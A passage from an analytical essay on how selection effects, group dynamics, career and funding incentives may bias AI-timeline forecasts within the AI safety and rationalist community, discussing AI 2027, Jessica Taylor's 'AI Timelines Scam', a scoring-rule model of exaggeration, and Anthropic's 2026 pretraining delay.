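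Three quarters of the readers have rejected the argument, and the rest, who accepted every step, believe it. Each sceptic's objection seems weak to most readers, because 70% of them would accept the step that the sceptic rejected. The believers can therefore honestly report that the people who know the argument best agree with it, and that most readers would think each critic is mistaken.

Members of the movement have described this filter themselves. Some add that an abrasive writer or an implausible opening can strengthen it, because doubters who stop reading early never rebut the later parts of the argument. The filter applies to any long argument, including correct ones; most people who understand general relativity also believe it. It is therefore no evidence against short timelines, but it does make agreement among people who have mastered the argument weaker evidence than it appears.

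People's conclusions about timelines also affect how much they work on the question. Someone convinced that AGI is five years away has a good reason to spend the next year writing about it, while someone who decides it is fifty years away will probably go back to their own work. The detailed models therefore come mostly from people who expect early dates. The *AI 2027* forecasters complain that very few people try to predict the future of AI, and they have offered to pay for criticism and run a contest for rival scenarios.

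Another filter keeps arguments for *short* timelines out of public discussion, which may therefore understate the case for them. If someone discovered that AGI was easier to build than people thought, the most convincing argument would explain how to build it, so a person worried about AI would keep quiet. But outsiders can't check unpublished arguments, so this possibility shouldn't change their estimates much.

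### Who leaves

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky suggested that groups lose their moderates after a scandal or a failed prediction, because the most doubtful members are likely to leave first. The remaining members then hear fewer doubts and encourage one another. He compared this to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape from a trap, each taking more than its share of the energy. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, a later LessWrong post, noted that Russell Hardin had already proposed the mechanism in a book arguing that rational choice explains much apparently irrational behaviour.

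Suppose a group's seven members put the chance of AGI within ten years at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, for an average of 60%. If the two most sceptical members leave, the average rises to 70% without anyone changing their mind. The member at 50%, who was close to the middle, is now the most sceptical. If that person leaves as well, the average reaches 75%.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the group around the novelist Ayn Rand. After members learned of her affair with Nathaniel Branden, many followed him into a less strict version of her philosophy, and the most devoted stayed with her. In another example, a few social democrats on a transhumanist mailing list insulted the libertarians until most of them left, and the list moved to the left. The people who stayed may also have hardened their views to justify staying, and neither anecdote separates this from the effect of others leaving.

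Yudkowsky advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. A strong sceptic makes milder disagreement look normal, and if the group expels that person, the next most sceptical member becomes the oddball. But Yudkowsky also took seriously the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that a science progresses only once its members stop explaining the basics to outsiders. AI safety researchers wouldn't get much research done if they had to defend the whole idea of AGI in every conversation.

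It's hard to say whether this has happened to the movement's timelines. Its biggest recent scandal was the collapse in November 2022 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor. Within weeks, a post titled "EA is probably undergoing 'Evaporative Cooling' right now" appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the fraud at FTX isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive, so the people who left in disgust didn't necessarily have long timelines.

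The movement may also lose people with short timelines. Someone who expects AGI within two years may work to exhaustion, and at least one member with short timelines has cited burnout as a reason for slowing down. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask former members what timelines they held when they left.

### Which forecasts travel

Suppose 100 forecasters publish their medians. Ten of them say 2027, 60 say 2034 and 30 say 2045. If readers share each 2027 forecast ten times and every other forecast once, the 2027 forecasts get 100 shares and the rest get 90 in total. More than half of the forecasts a casual reader sees are then for 2027, although 90 of the 100 forecasters chose a later year.

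Something like this happened in 2025, when Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on LessWrong, proposed that the movement reconsider its focus on doom if the world felt much the same in 2028. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people Habryka knew with reasonably short timelines thought the most likely period was something like 2032 to 2037. *AI 2027* was particularly aggressive by comparison. Habryka roughly estimated that 80% of the predictions people had registered gave no reason to reassess in 2028.

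Valentine, who had joined the rationalist community in 2011, had heard almost nothing except worry about the next few years. Told that this was not the usual forecast, Valentine answered, "I honestly didn't know that". If someone with fourteen years' experience of the community could mistake the most vocal members' forecast for the usual one, outsiders had little chance of telling the two apart.

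Another commenter explained how the mistake arises. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, each had its own website. *AI 2027* also had animated graphics, a YouTube video and a famous collaborator, the blogger Scott Alexander. Members also often cited a Metaculus forecast of January 2027 for "weakly general AI" as evidence that experts expected human-level AGI within a few years, but said little about the difference between the two.

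Habryka agreed that coverage favoured very early dates, but partly defended this on planning grounds, since governments must act now if AI arrives early. Habryka also expected many people to conclude that the movement had confidently predicted early dates and to hold this against it later, and was keen to help produce something like *AI 2027* for longer timelines. A reply pointed out that dramatic forecasts would spread even without this planning argument, so it would be a coincidence if the extra attention they get were the right amount. Readers should first discount for that extra attention and then decide how much attention early dates deserve.

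None of this requires anyone to exaggerate. When Valentine wondered whether *AI 2027* had used a short timeline to frighten people, Kokotajlo replied that the date had been an honest estimate. Over the year before that reply, Kokotajlo's median had moved about a year later, to the end of 2028.

Habryka's range covers a circle of acquaintances and leaves out members with long timelines, so the typical date across the whole movement may have been even later. The best-known forecast has probably become less unusual since the evidence from late 2026.

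### What discussion adds

When like-minded people talk, they often move further in the direction they already leaned. Social psychologists call this *group polarisation*. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary-school students to rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, first alone, then by agreement in groups of four, then alone again. The students began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after the discussions.

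David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran a similar experiment in Colorado in 2005. They brought together about 60 people from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Ten groups, each drawn from a single city, discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and opinions within each group generally became more alike.

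A group can become more extreme through good reasoning. Suppose six people start at even odds on early AGI, and each finds an independent piece of evidence in its favor with a likelihood ratio of 2. Alone, each should say 67%. After they pool their evidence, the odds are 64 to 1, and all six should say 98%. But pooled evidence can't explain why groups also become more extreme when their members exchange hardly any information. Members of the movement have mostly read the same reports, so an hour's conversation should usually move them much less than it moves the six people above.

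A group that polarised steadily would keep moving its dates earlier, whatever the news. Kokotajlo's timelines shortened between 2020 and 2024, then lengthened over the following year. Demski's move in both directions, depending on who he is with. Neither pattern fits a steady move toward earlier dates, though two people are a tiny sample and both are used to arguing with people who disagree. A newcomer whose friends all expect AGI by 2030 is much more like the people in Boulder. So is a student in a department where everyone thinks AGI is hype, though that student should drift toward later dates.

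### Beliefs as badges

People may also hold on to a belief because they would lose their place in a group if they gave it up. *Changing Minds* (2026), an essay that contrasts this idea with a Bayesian picture of belief, makes the strong claim that beliefs about contested political and social issues work primarily as signals of group identity, and that updating one means leaving the group. People who left the movement could lose a lot. Transformer describes researchers, especially in effective altruist and rationalist circles, who sometimes live with, date and spend time online with only each other.

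The best-known evidence for such *identity-protective reasoning* comes from an experiment that Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2017. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Patients who used the cream were therefore less likely to improve (75% did, compared with 84% of the others), but someone who looked only at the 223 could conclude that the cream works.

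Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of banning concealed handguns, with crime rising or falling in place of the rash. They were better at finding the right answer when it suited their politics. This advantage was about 25 percentage points among participants who were bad with numbers and about 45 among those who were good with them. If that result holds generally, the many mathematicians and programmers in the movement would be especially good at defending what their friends believe.

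Kahan's finding may not hold. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. They again found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but did not find good evidence that numerical skill made this worse in the way Kahan's theory predicts. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative American sample.

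The basic effect is also hard to interpret. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook point out that people's politics go together with their existing beliefs about the facts. Someone who already has good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime should be suspicious of a single table suggesting otherwise. Similarly, a member of the movement who checks a sceptical paper more carefully than an optimistic one may be protecting their friendships, or may just find the sceptical conclusion less plausible.

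A more revealing test would be whether members lose standing when they change their dates. Kokotajlo lengthened a famous timeline in public and described doing so as "really nice, psychologically". Tsvi argues on LessWrong for much longer timelines than most people there hold. Both are established writers, and a newcomer might have less freedom. But membership seems to depend more on concern about AI than on any particular date. One commenter told Valentine that a quiet 2028 would be evidence for longer timelines but hardly any evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes. A member can therefore accept a later date and still belong, but would find it harder to stay after deciding that the danger was imaginary.

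### Bubble or echo chamber

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can become closed. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear certain voices, often by accident. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Exposure to the missing arguments can end an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because members have been told to expect attacks from ignorant or dishonest critics and take the criticism as confirmation.

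There are good reasons to suspect that the AI safety community is a bubble. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the movement's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and sustain a single community with its own values and methods. A student can get a reading group, a career plan and an audience for their first paper from the same network. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture and heavy reliance on reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. But Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography examines how the community produces and spreads ideas, and doesn't measure how much any of this affects members' timelines.

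In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. They analysed 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them.

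The figure is weaker evidence about timelines than it first seems. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, so many of their "safety" authors may have no tie to the movement, and they left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the movement's writing appears. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. People can also read critics without writing papers with them. The outsiders who matter most on timelines are machine learning researchers, economists and professional forecasters, and the study didn't treat them as separate groups.

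AI safety researchers form close circles partly because it saves time. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that a stranger's application has to be vetted, while an acquaintance can just send a message. In 2023, the AI professor David Krueger listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Relying on existing contacts in this way also makes it easy for a group to cut itself off from outside views.

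The evidence for an echo chamber is more mixed. Valentine complained that members call other people "NPCs", after the mindless background characters in video games. A member who sees outsiders that way has an excuse to ignore them. But members also criticise their own community freely. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer questioned 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others. Eight said the community was too insular, and four said its members didn't think for themselves enough. The interviewer had asked about the community's mistakes, so complaints were to be expected, and the experts who didn't mention insularity may or may not have been worried about it. Still, if the community were an echo chamber, fewer members should be willing to say so on the record.

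Taillandier and colleagues found a similar openness in interviews with effective altruists and people who study existential risk. The interviewees disagreed about whether AI safety deserved priority at all, and a researcher at Open Philanthropy described a disconnect between the leaders, who favoured it, and the rest of the community. Another interviewee hoped that the shift in focus to the far future was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Most of these interviews took place between 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since.

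### How critics fare

In April 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that on January 1, 2030, AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. The critic described the people who keep predicting early AGI as insular, intolerant of disagreement and closed to even gentle criticism. To the critic, they seemed to be giving each other shorter and shorter timelines, from ten years to five, then three, then two.

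An AI safety researcher who also doubted that models like ChatGPT would lead to AGI replied that they had recently discussed those doubts with a couple of dozen colleagues at an effective altruism conference. Nearly everyone wanted to hear about them, so often that the researcher got annoyed at repeating the explanation, and most people had substantive counterarguments. But several newcomers seemed never to have considered that such models might not lead to AGI. Many of the others put the probability that AGI would need a completely different approach at perhaps 10% or 20%, then spent most of their time thinking and talking as if it wouldn't.

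The critic thought the newcomers proved the charge, while another commenter thought the researcher's account refuted it. Nguyen's distinction between bubbles and echo chambers resolves most of this disagreement. Newcomers who have never heard a common objection are in a bubble, but colleagues who are eager to hear it are not in an echo chamber.

Other replies were less friendly. One person called the critic's use of benchmark scores "disingenuous", and a dispute about Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that language models will lead to AGI, came to include a video mocking him. Such ridicule of a well-qualified sceptic is what we would expect in an echo chamber. But the person who dismissed LeCun also claimed that his predictions about language models had quickly failed, and a poor record is a fair reason to trust someone less. The critic had also been blunt, calling the community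 intellectually unhealthy.

The movement treated its most thorough critic of 2025 much better. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a very long attack on the model behind *AI 2027*. The model forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that an AI company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. It extrapolated the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people. It gave nearly half the weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity in under four years, even if AI starts out able to do only a nanosecond's work.

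The forecasters sent their full draft to Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, before publication. They later paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they rejected most of titotal's objections and defended the curve, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit. But they admitted outright errors. Fixing the bugs and weaknesses that titotal and Johnson found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing only the mistakes that titotal directly identified moved the median by nine months.

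Other members mostly admired titotal's critique. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, said everyone agreed it was high quality, and *The practical value of flawed models* called it "phenomenal" while defending the use of imperfect models. But Mowshowitz objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. A LessWrong commenter thought Mowshowitz was worrying too much about that word and about whether anyone meant to lower *AI 2027*'s prestige.

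This is strong evidence against the claim that the movement can't tolerate criticism, because titotal disputed the foundations of its most famous forecast and got paid. It is weaker evidence about criticism in general, because the critique included working code and identified precise errors, which rationalists particularly respect. Someone who finds the whole subject implausible but can't point to a faulty line of code might be received less warmly.

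The correction also reached far fewer people than the forecast did. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and a video about it got millions of views. The revised median appeared months later, partway through a long technical reply on LessWrong.

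## Money, careers and status

A forecast of early AGI can bring attention and money to the people who make it. Within a few weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's team had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, and 166,000 people had watched one of their interviews. A similar scenario set in 2061 would probably have drawn less attention. This doesn't show that the team chose its date for the attention. But forecasters can see which dates attract notice and funding, and over the years some may adjust their stated forecasts toward those dates, or come to believe the adjusted forecasts.

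### Taylor's argument

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, made the best-known version of this case in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". The rationalist writer Zack Davis summarized it in a 2025 email to the reporter Cade Metz, which appears in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. According to Davis, people have an incentive to convince themselves that AGI is near because short timelines make their projects look important.

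Taylor first argues that optimistic entrepreneurs raise more money than cautious ones, and that an AI project is worth more if AI can be built soon. Her example is the Human Brain Project, which got €1.3 billion from the European Union. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. Taylor says many people already considered the project a failure by 2013.

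Fear of rivals brings in more money. Taylor recalls the "missile gap", the US Air Force's false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the US, which helped justify building American ones. She sees a similar pattern in the reaction to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a failed government attempt to create AI that began in 1982 and cost about $400 million. She had heard the same reasoning in conversations about AI risk, where people argued that they had to build AGI first because DeepMind or China would build it soon and wouldn't make it safe. They also said they had to plan in private so that these rivals wouldn't get ideas. Anyone who accepts this reasoning provides money and, because the planning is private, gives up the chance to check the claims behind it.

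Secrecy can be justified, since an argument that AGI is easy to build may show someone how to build it. As a compromise, one commenter on the essay suggested that forecasters publish their full probability distribution and say what share of their reasoning they were keeping private, so that outsiders would know how much they had to take on trust.

Taylor also argues that the field punishes its critics. AI researchers shunned Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not produce general intelligence. Her modern example is Gary Marcus, who pointed out on Twitter in 2018 that a pioneer of deep learning now seemed to share his doubts about it, and got mostly hostile replies. Taylor quoted one from Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, and took him to mean that everybody already knew deep learning couldn't reason. On that reading, Lipton agreed with Marcus but attacked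 him for saying so.

The weakest part of the essay is its main modern example of the field punishing a sceptic, which turned out to be a quarrel between two sceptics. Lipton politely commented that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context. He added that Marcus himself tended to talk optimistically about AGI in the fairly near term, and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus. Taylor apologised and linked to Lipton's reply. Other readers thought the quarrel was about who deserved credit for being first.

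Taylor described her evidence as "highly suggestive", not proof, and said that technical arguments mattered for forecasting AGI. She left them out partly because she had little to add to what Marcus had written. She also said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit. Her essay therefore explains why people might believe in early AGI if the evidence for it is poor, and readers who think the evidence is good have much less need for such an explanation.

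### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor was sometimes accusing people of lying and sometimes making the much milder claim that they honestly report biased reasoning. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then retreated to saying that she probably had some bias, like everyone else.

Taylor answered that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying, but she knew he ran a pyramid scheme. Such schemes can work without anyone inside them being aware of it, and often work better that way. She was right that a group can mislead people even if none of its members are lying. But the word "scam" still leads readers to expect that someone is deceiving people knowingly, and she hadn't identified anyone who was.

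Alexander's other main complaint was that she had looked at only one side. He compared this to listing the reasons Americans might be biased toward the Democratic Party, such as their families and the adverts they had seen, without mentioning that Republicans have families and see adverts too. He thought she could have written an equally compelling essay proving a bias toward *long* timelines. Taylor denied this. She agreed that some pressures favour mainstream views, including medium-to-long timelines, and said that people could model those as well. She claimed only that active pressures toward short timelines existed. That claim is reasonable, and she gave some support for it, but it leaves open whether the pressures favour short or long timelines overall.

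One AI safety researcher who reviewed Taylor's essay agreed that the incentives were real and had a strong effect in practice. The reviewer still put significant probability on short timelines but declined to explain why because the reasons were too complicated, and admitted that this was exactly what Taylor was complaining about.

Taylor's side of the thread looks weaker in hindsight. Six years later, a commenter who had worried in 2019 about a coming crash in AI hype admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and wrote that the "AI boosters" had been "directionally correct" whatever their incentives. The concession was about AI's importance, not about when AGI would arrive. Taylor had ended her essay with a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. That period doesn't end until 2029, but their answer looks far less foolish in December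 2026 than it did to her.

### What a reward does to an honest number

Taylor describes these pressures in words, but a small model shows how strong they need to be. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and states probability *q*. Afterwards they pay a penalty equal to the square of their error: (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. On average, they expect to pay:

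expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't do anything about the first term on the right. The second is zero when *q* equals *p*, so honesty is the best policy. Now add a reward of *b* times the stated probability, because bigger numbers bring more invitations or grants. The forecaster does best by making *bq* − (*q* − *p*)² as large as possible, which gives:

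best report = p + b/2

If *b* is 0.2, someone who believes 30% does best by reporting 40%. The extra ten points add 0.02 to the reward and only 0.01 to the expected penalty. The first point of exaggeration has an even better ratio, adding 0.002 to the reward and 0.0001 to the penalty. So a forecaster who cares about accuracy and would never tell a big lie still has a reason to exaggerate slightly.

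The shift is the same size whatever the forecaster believes, so it is most misleading for unlikely events. A person who believes 2% would say 12%. The shift also grows as the penalty for error shrinks. If the penalty is half as large, a person who believes 30% says 50%, and most people who talk about AI timelines never face a formal penalty. A forecaster who would look foolish for giving a high number has a negative *b*. If *b* is −0.2, a forecaster who believes 30% says 20%.

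Forecasts of catastrophe are different, because if they come true there may be nobody left to check them. The forecaster is then penalized only when the event doesn't happen, so the expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*q*² and the best report is *b* / (2(1 − *p*)), up to a maximum of 100%. With *b* still at 0.2, someone who believes 90% should report 100%, because by their own estimate there is a nine in ten chance that nobody will be around to bring up the exaggeration. Someone who believes 30% should report only 14%, because they would be penalized for a false alarm but get no credit for a correct warning.

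People who predict doom are sometimes said to have nothing to lose, which is roughly right only for those who are nearly certain of it. The others have to consider how they will be judged if no catastrophe happens, because otherwise nobody will be left to judge them, and in that case their warnings will look wrong. So unless someone is paying for alarm, the safest prediction is that everything will be fine. This reasoning doesn't apply if AGI arrives and people survive, since they can then check who was right.

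So far the model covers only what people say, but their beliefs can shift to match. Someone who has told donors 40% for years has also spent those years collecting arguments for 40%, and may no longer remember thinking 30%. Colleagues may also take the stated number as sincere. If newcomers believe the 40% and face the same reward, they will say 50%, and the people who learn from them will say 60%, which is twice what the evidence supported even though each generation exaggerated by only ten points.

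Incentives can also change what a field believes without anyone exaggerating, changing their mind or feeling pressured. If a funder prefers applicants who say short timelines have a 40% chance of being right, the people who sincerely believe that will get the grants, and they will probably argue for it better than anyone who is pretending. People who believe the chance is 20% will find other work, so the average estimate in the field will rise.

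### Who gains from which date

AI companies benefit when people expect their next model to be much better than their last. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors would be unlikely to pay that much for a company they expected to stall. People in the industry also tend to forecast earlier dates than outsiders. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century. Some of the gap comes from insiders' access to unreleased models rather than from salesmanship.

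Companies gain less obviously from saying that AI will soon be *dangerous*, since this invites regulation, but some observers think they do. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic's public concern for safety strengthens its position in the market. When Anthropic suggested earlier in 2026 that the world might need a way to slow AI down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine.

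Amodei (2026) more or less confirms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can attract talented staff by being visibly worried about safety. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He presents this as a way of spreading good behaviour through the industry, and it may well be one.

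Taylor's point about rivals still applies. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Unlike the missile gap, this race is real. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. People can still use a real race as a convenient excuse, but the employees' statement is harder to explain that way, because they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down, including their own employers.

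In 2019 Alexander pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, so commercial hype couldn't explain their views. Someone replied that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because they sell advice and frightened people want more of it. That incentive explains warnings of danger better than it explains short timelines. If AGI is fifty years away, donors will give their money to something else. If it is eighteen months away, a think tank has hardly any time to advise anyone, and a programme that takes five years to train a researcher is pointless. A safety organisation benefits most from a date that is soon enough to worry people but late enough for its work to matter, perhaps five to fifteen years away.

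Short timelines can also be useful to campaigners. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which wants an indefinite halt to the development of more powerful models, says that a good timeline estimate can be worth making partly "as a tool for outreach" and gives *AI 2027* as an example. She states this incentive openly, but she also argues that most new estimates make no difference to anyone with a strong plan, because the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years. PauseAI would want the same halt whether the date were 2027 or 2040, so it has less need to exaggerate than a group whose plan only makes sense if AGI is imminent.

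Academics have incentives in both directions. Bold promises help to win grants, but many AI professors remember earlier booms that ended badly and would rather not sound like the people who caused them.

Critics build careers too. Yann LeCun once challenged Marcus to "stop making a career of criticizing" deep learning without offering practical alternatives, though he quickly conceded that a critic doesn't need an alternative to be right. But a critic whose readers come for scepticism stands to lose readers by announcing that AGI is near. Journalists also have a better story if the movement's members resemble a religious sect than if they formed their views by studying graphs. Davis complained to Metz that his coverage leaned too heavily on the comparison with religion and missed why people found the arguments convincing.

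### Competing to be worried

Individual members are often rewarded with standing among their friends. A commenter on Valentine's essay about fear of AI described members announcing the end of the world every time a new model comes out. The commenter took the unspoken message to be that whoever worries most must be the cleverest and the quickest to spot a threat to the tribe. In this account, members try to outdo one another until somebody says the world will end next month, which is too absurd even for the group, although the commenter thought the group was starting to tolerate more extreme claims. Another commenter, who had stopped brooding about AI strategy, recalled that stopping earlier would have been frightening because much of their feeling of social safety had depended on being someone who brooded.

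A contest like this could easily shorten timelines, because everyone can see who has named the earliest date, while a better argument takes much longer to explain. But members can also compete by raising their probability of catastrophe without changing the date. They can win respect for a careful model as well as for alarm, particularly among people who enjoy finding mistakes. These accounts are also two people's recollections, in a thread where several others said that nothing in the essay matched their own experience.

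Michael Vassar, who ran MIRI when it was called the Singularity Institute, made a related claim, telling Metz that the market for apocalyptic warnings was growing faster than anyone could earn credit through correct predictions. His evidence was that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used to be the big name and had been "incredibly vindicated", but that we now hear much more about Yudkowsky, who in Vassar's view has no similar record. But Kurzweil has been forecasting human-level AI by 2029 for decades. At most, the comparison shows that alarm now attracts more attention than optimism. It doesn't show that predicting early dates helps, because both men talked about AGI long before most people took it seriously.

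### What funders will pay for

The clearest link between timelines and money in the movement is that funders told Benson-Tilsen that short timelines made human intelligence enhancement irrelevant. This was sensible on their assumptions, since a project that needs thirty years is worth little if AGI takes ten. But the decision also affects what people will tell those funders in the future.

Suppose a funder backs nine teams whose work should produce results within five years and one whose work will take thirty. The people on the nine teams either already believed in short timelines or now have an incentive to. When the funder later asks its grantees about AI timelines, nine of the ten teams give short ones, and the funder concludes that the experts agree, though their answers partly reflect its own opinion. People with slow projects learn to describe them as fast or leave the field, so fewer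 remain to disagree the next time the funder asks. Any funder with an opinion can create this loop, including one who believes in long timelines.

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* charges that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford had timelines that were too long, that these beliefs "were in control of funding", and that the same people promoted these beliefs at the expense of saner ones. As late as 2020, it says, Open Philanthropy's position centred on Cotra's report, whose median was about thirty years away, and leaders who disagreed mostly expected AGI even later. In the surrounding discussion, Cotra gets less blame than the people who chose and paid for the forecast.

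The charge rests partly on memory, and the post invites readers to refute it. But the 2020 median is on record, and it is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which money produces short timelines. For several years, an ambitious newcomer who wanted the approval of the movement's largest AI funder would have done well to say 2050. Members who moved to 2030 before the funders did were going against the financial incentive. Those who moved afterwards may have been responding to it, so they are the first group to examine for the influence of funding.

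### Looking for the effect in what people do

Showing that people have an incentive is much easier than showing that it changed their minds. Funding patterns can't settle this alone, because people with short timelines would receive more money whether the funding had changed their views or funders had chosen them for views they already held. A clearer test would use a change in funding that had nothing to do with AI, such as the collapse of FTX in November 2022, which suddenly cut off money to some people in the movement and not to others. ChatGPT came out the same month and presumably changed everybody's timelines, but it should have affected both groups about equally. If people who lost FTX grants later had longer timelines than similar people who kept their funding, that would be fairly good evidence that the money had been keeping their timelines short.

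Job changes also provide some evidence. If someone's median timeline shortens by three years after they join an AI company, the cause could be owning shares or seeing unreleased models. People who leave are more informative, because they give up the salary but keep most of what they know. Kokotajlo kept his short timelines after leaving OpenAI, which suggests that pay doesn't explain them, though he now works for a group whose reputation rests on predicting an early date. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed. If so, the company's interests can't have created his concern, but they could still have affected the dates he gives.

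Kokotajlo's forecasts are also a useful test because his incentives have stayed roughly the same while his dates have moved both later and earlier. After *AI 2027* came out, his median moved from 2028 to around 2030, although having made a famous early forecast gave him a reason to stick to it. In August 2026 he put a 50% chance on AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff arriving before 2029. By November, after METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Constant incentives can't explain why his forecasts moved in both directions, but they could still have made every forecast a year or two too early.

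### What Anthropic's delay is worth as evidence

People who give something up to act on a forecast are more believable than people who only state it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

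The delay may have set Anthropic back less than that suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He considers Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next more important. If the company kept that promise throughout the period of rapid progress, he expects this would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

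Anthropic's CEO announced the training delay less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. That is a gain of roughly $130 billion at the share count implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation. A morning's trading is weak evidence about causes, and the essay contained other news, but the gain makes the delay less convincing as a sacrifice.

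A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use the computing power for later stages of training anyway. Others answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic had made more expensive changes, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safe.

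Giansiracusa may be right that Amodei wants to keep going, but that wouldn't prove Amodei's warnings insincere either. One commenter supposed that Amodei thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. With those numbers, a person who was terrified of AI would still refuse to stop alone and would ask everyone to slow down together, which is what Amodei does.

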